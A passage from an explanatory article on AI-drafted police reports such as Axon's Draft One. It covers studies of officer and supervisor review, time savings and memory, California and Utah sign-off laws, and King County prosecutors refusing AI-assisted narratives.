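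A department that keeps the original AI drafts can measure what share of errors its officers catch. It could take a random sample of reports, compare each original draft with the footage to find the errors, and count how many the officer corrected before signing.

### Axon's case and the evidence so far

Axon argues that the forced steps make officers read the rest of the draft as well. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly by Axon staff, says that the placeholders give officers "ample opportunity and incentive" to read and edit, and presents the placeholders and the full-name signature as protection against automation bias. It also says that the model does not choose the charge or predict whether the officer made an arrest, and that the officer's entries on these points do not influence the draft. Axon says in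 its product sheet, *Draft One*, that it has turned off the model's "creativity" to prevent speculation. The Australian error shows that this setting doesn't guarantee a correct draft.

Kulkarni and colleagues had 24 experts compare 113 pairs of reports without knowing which were written with Draft One. The assisted reports scored higher on terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75), and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. The experiment did not measure accuracy or compare Draft One with and without its safeguards, so it can't show whether the safeguards work.

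In an independent experiment, the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues gave 80 reports to 92 police supervisors, who had spent an average of almost 22 years approving reports. According to the ACLU, 20 of the reports came from Draft One. The supervisors rated these AI-assisted reports as less complete and less accurate, placing them at roughly the 36th percentile for accuracy instead of the 50th. Yet they approved them as often as the other reports, about 22% of the time. A second reviewer may therefore judge a report to be weaker and still be just as likely to approve it.

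The accuracy result needs to be replicated, because accuracy was one of six ratings and a difference of that size would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The AI reports scored lower on all six, but someone who finds a report inaccurate will probably mark it down for completeness too, so the ratings are not independent evidence.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how much officers edit Draft One's text or which of its errors survive their review. Without such a study, neither Axon nor its critics can say how well the officer's sign-off works.

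The time officers save is only indirect evidence of how carefully they review drafts. Kulkarni and colleagues report that users claimed to save about 22 minutes per report. Adams says in Just Science's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast funded by the US Department of Justice, that his team's randomised trial found no saving, although about half of the officers believed they had saved time. EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, also concluded after a trial that the software didn't save them time. If careful review uses up the time that drafting saves, a department that bought the software to save time will be tempted to ask for less review.

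Adams worries more about memory. He argues that people remember an event better when they have written about it, so an officer who only reviews a draft may recall less when he testifies a year later. Another guest, former deputy police chief Christian Quinn, imagines an officer telling a court, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it." The draft may also shape what the officer remembers, which would weaken his one advantage over a radiologist.

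Adams suggests that officers begin with their own notes or dictation, let the AI turn these into prose, and then edit every sentence. This resembles asking a radiologist for her opinion before she sees the draft. Officers could give their own account in Draft One's step for additional details, but they can skip that step, and Axon doesn't store what they say there. A department could require officers to write a short account before the AI drafts the report, and keep that account on file.

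Officers also need access to the evidence. The editor can display the recording beside the draft, but permission to view recordings is off by default in new user roles that a department creates. People in those roles can still generate drafts from transcripts. An officer without this permission can check the draft against the transcript but has only his memory for spotting errors in the transcript itself.

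### What California and Utah require

Two states legally require sign-off on AI-assisted police reports. Utah's legislature passed its law unanimously, and the governor signed it in March 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025). California adopted SB 524 that October (Digital Policy Alert, *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*, 2025). The table compares the enacted texts from AGORA's *California SB 524* and the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

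| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 7 May 2025 |
| Disclosure | The report names the AI program and states that AI wrote all or part of it | The report states that it contains AI-generated content |
| Signature | The officer verifies that he reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct | The author certifies that he read and reviewed the report for accuracy |
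| First AI draft | The agency keeps it as long as the official report | No requirement |
| Audit trail | Identifies who used the AI and any footage it drew on | No requirement |

California law defines the official report as the version the officer has signed, and an AI draft does not count as the officer's statement. The law also requires departments to keep the draft as long as the report, so a California department that uses Draft One has to turn on the retention option and be careful with a related setting that deletes drafts along with the footage. Axon's guide warns departments to leave that setting off if they keep reports longer than recordings.

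Neither law requires software to block an unsigned report or departments to measure how many errors their officers catch. A department can comply with a policy and a signature line. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have gone further by making agencies publish which safeguards they require, which they leave off and which they let staff bypass. The bill passed the Senate 28–0 but did not become law. FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) records that the House struck out its enacting clause on 6 March.

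### Prosecutors who refuse AI-drafted reports

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, have refused to accept any police narrative produced with AI assistance. In a memo quoted by EFF, they left open the possibility of relying on such reports in future. According to DonanımHaber, they refused because reports had mixed up witness names and placed officers at scenes they had not attended. An officer who signs a report with such an error can lose credibility in court, even if the rest of the account is true.

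Refusing AI-drafted reports moves the gate from the police to prosecutors, but prosecutors can enforce the refusal only if they know which reports used AI. The supervisors in Adams's experiment did no better than chance at telling them apart, so prosecutors have to rely on the police to disclose it. Draft One can add a disclosure to each draft automatically, but the officer can delete it before submitting or copying the text. The audit trail will still show that the officer used the software, but it belongs to the police department, and a prosecutor would have to ask for it.
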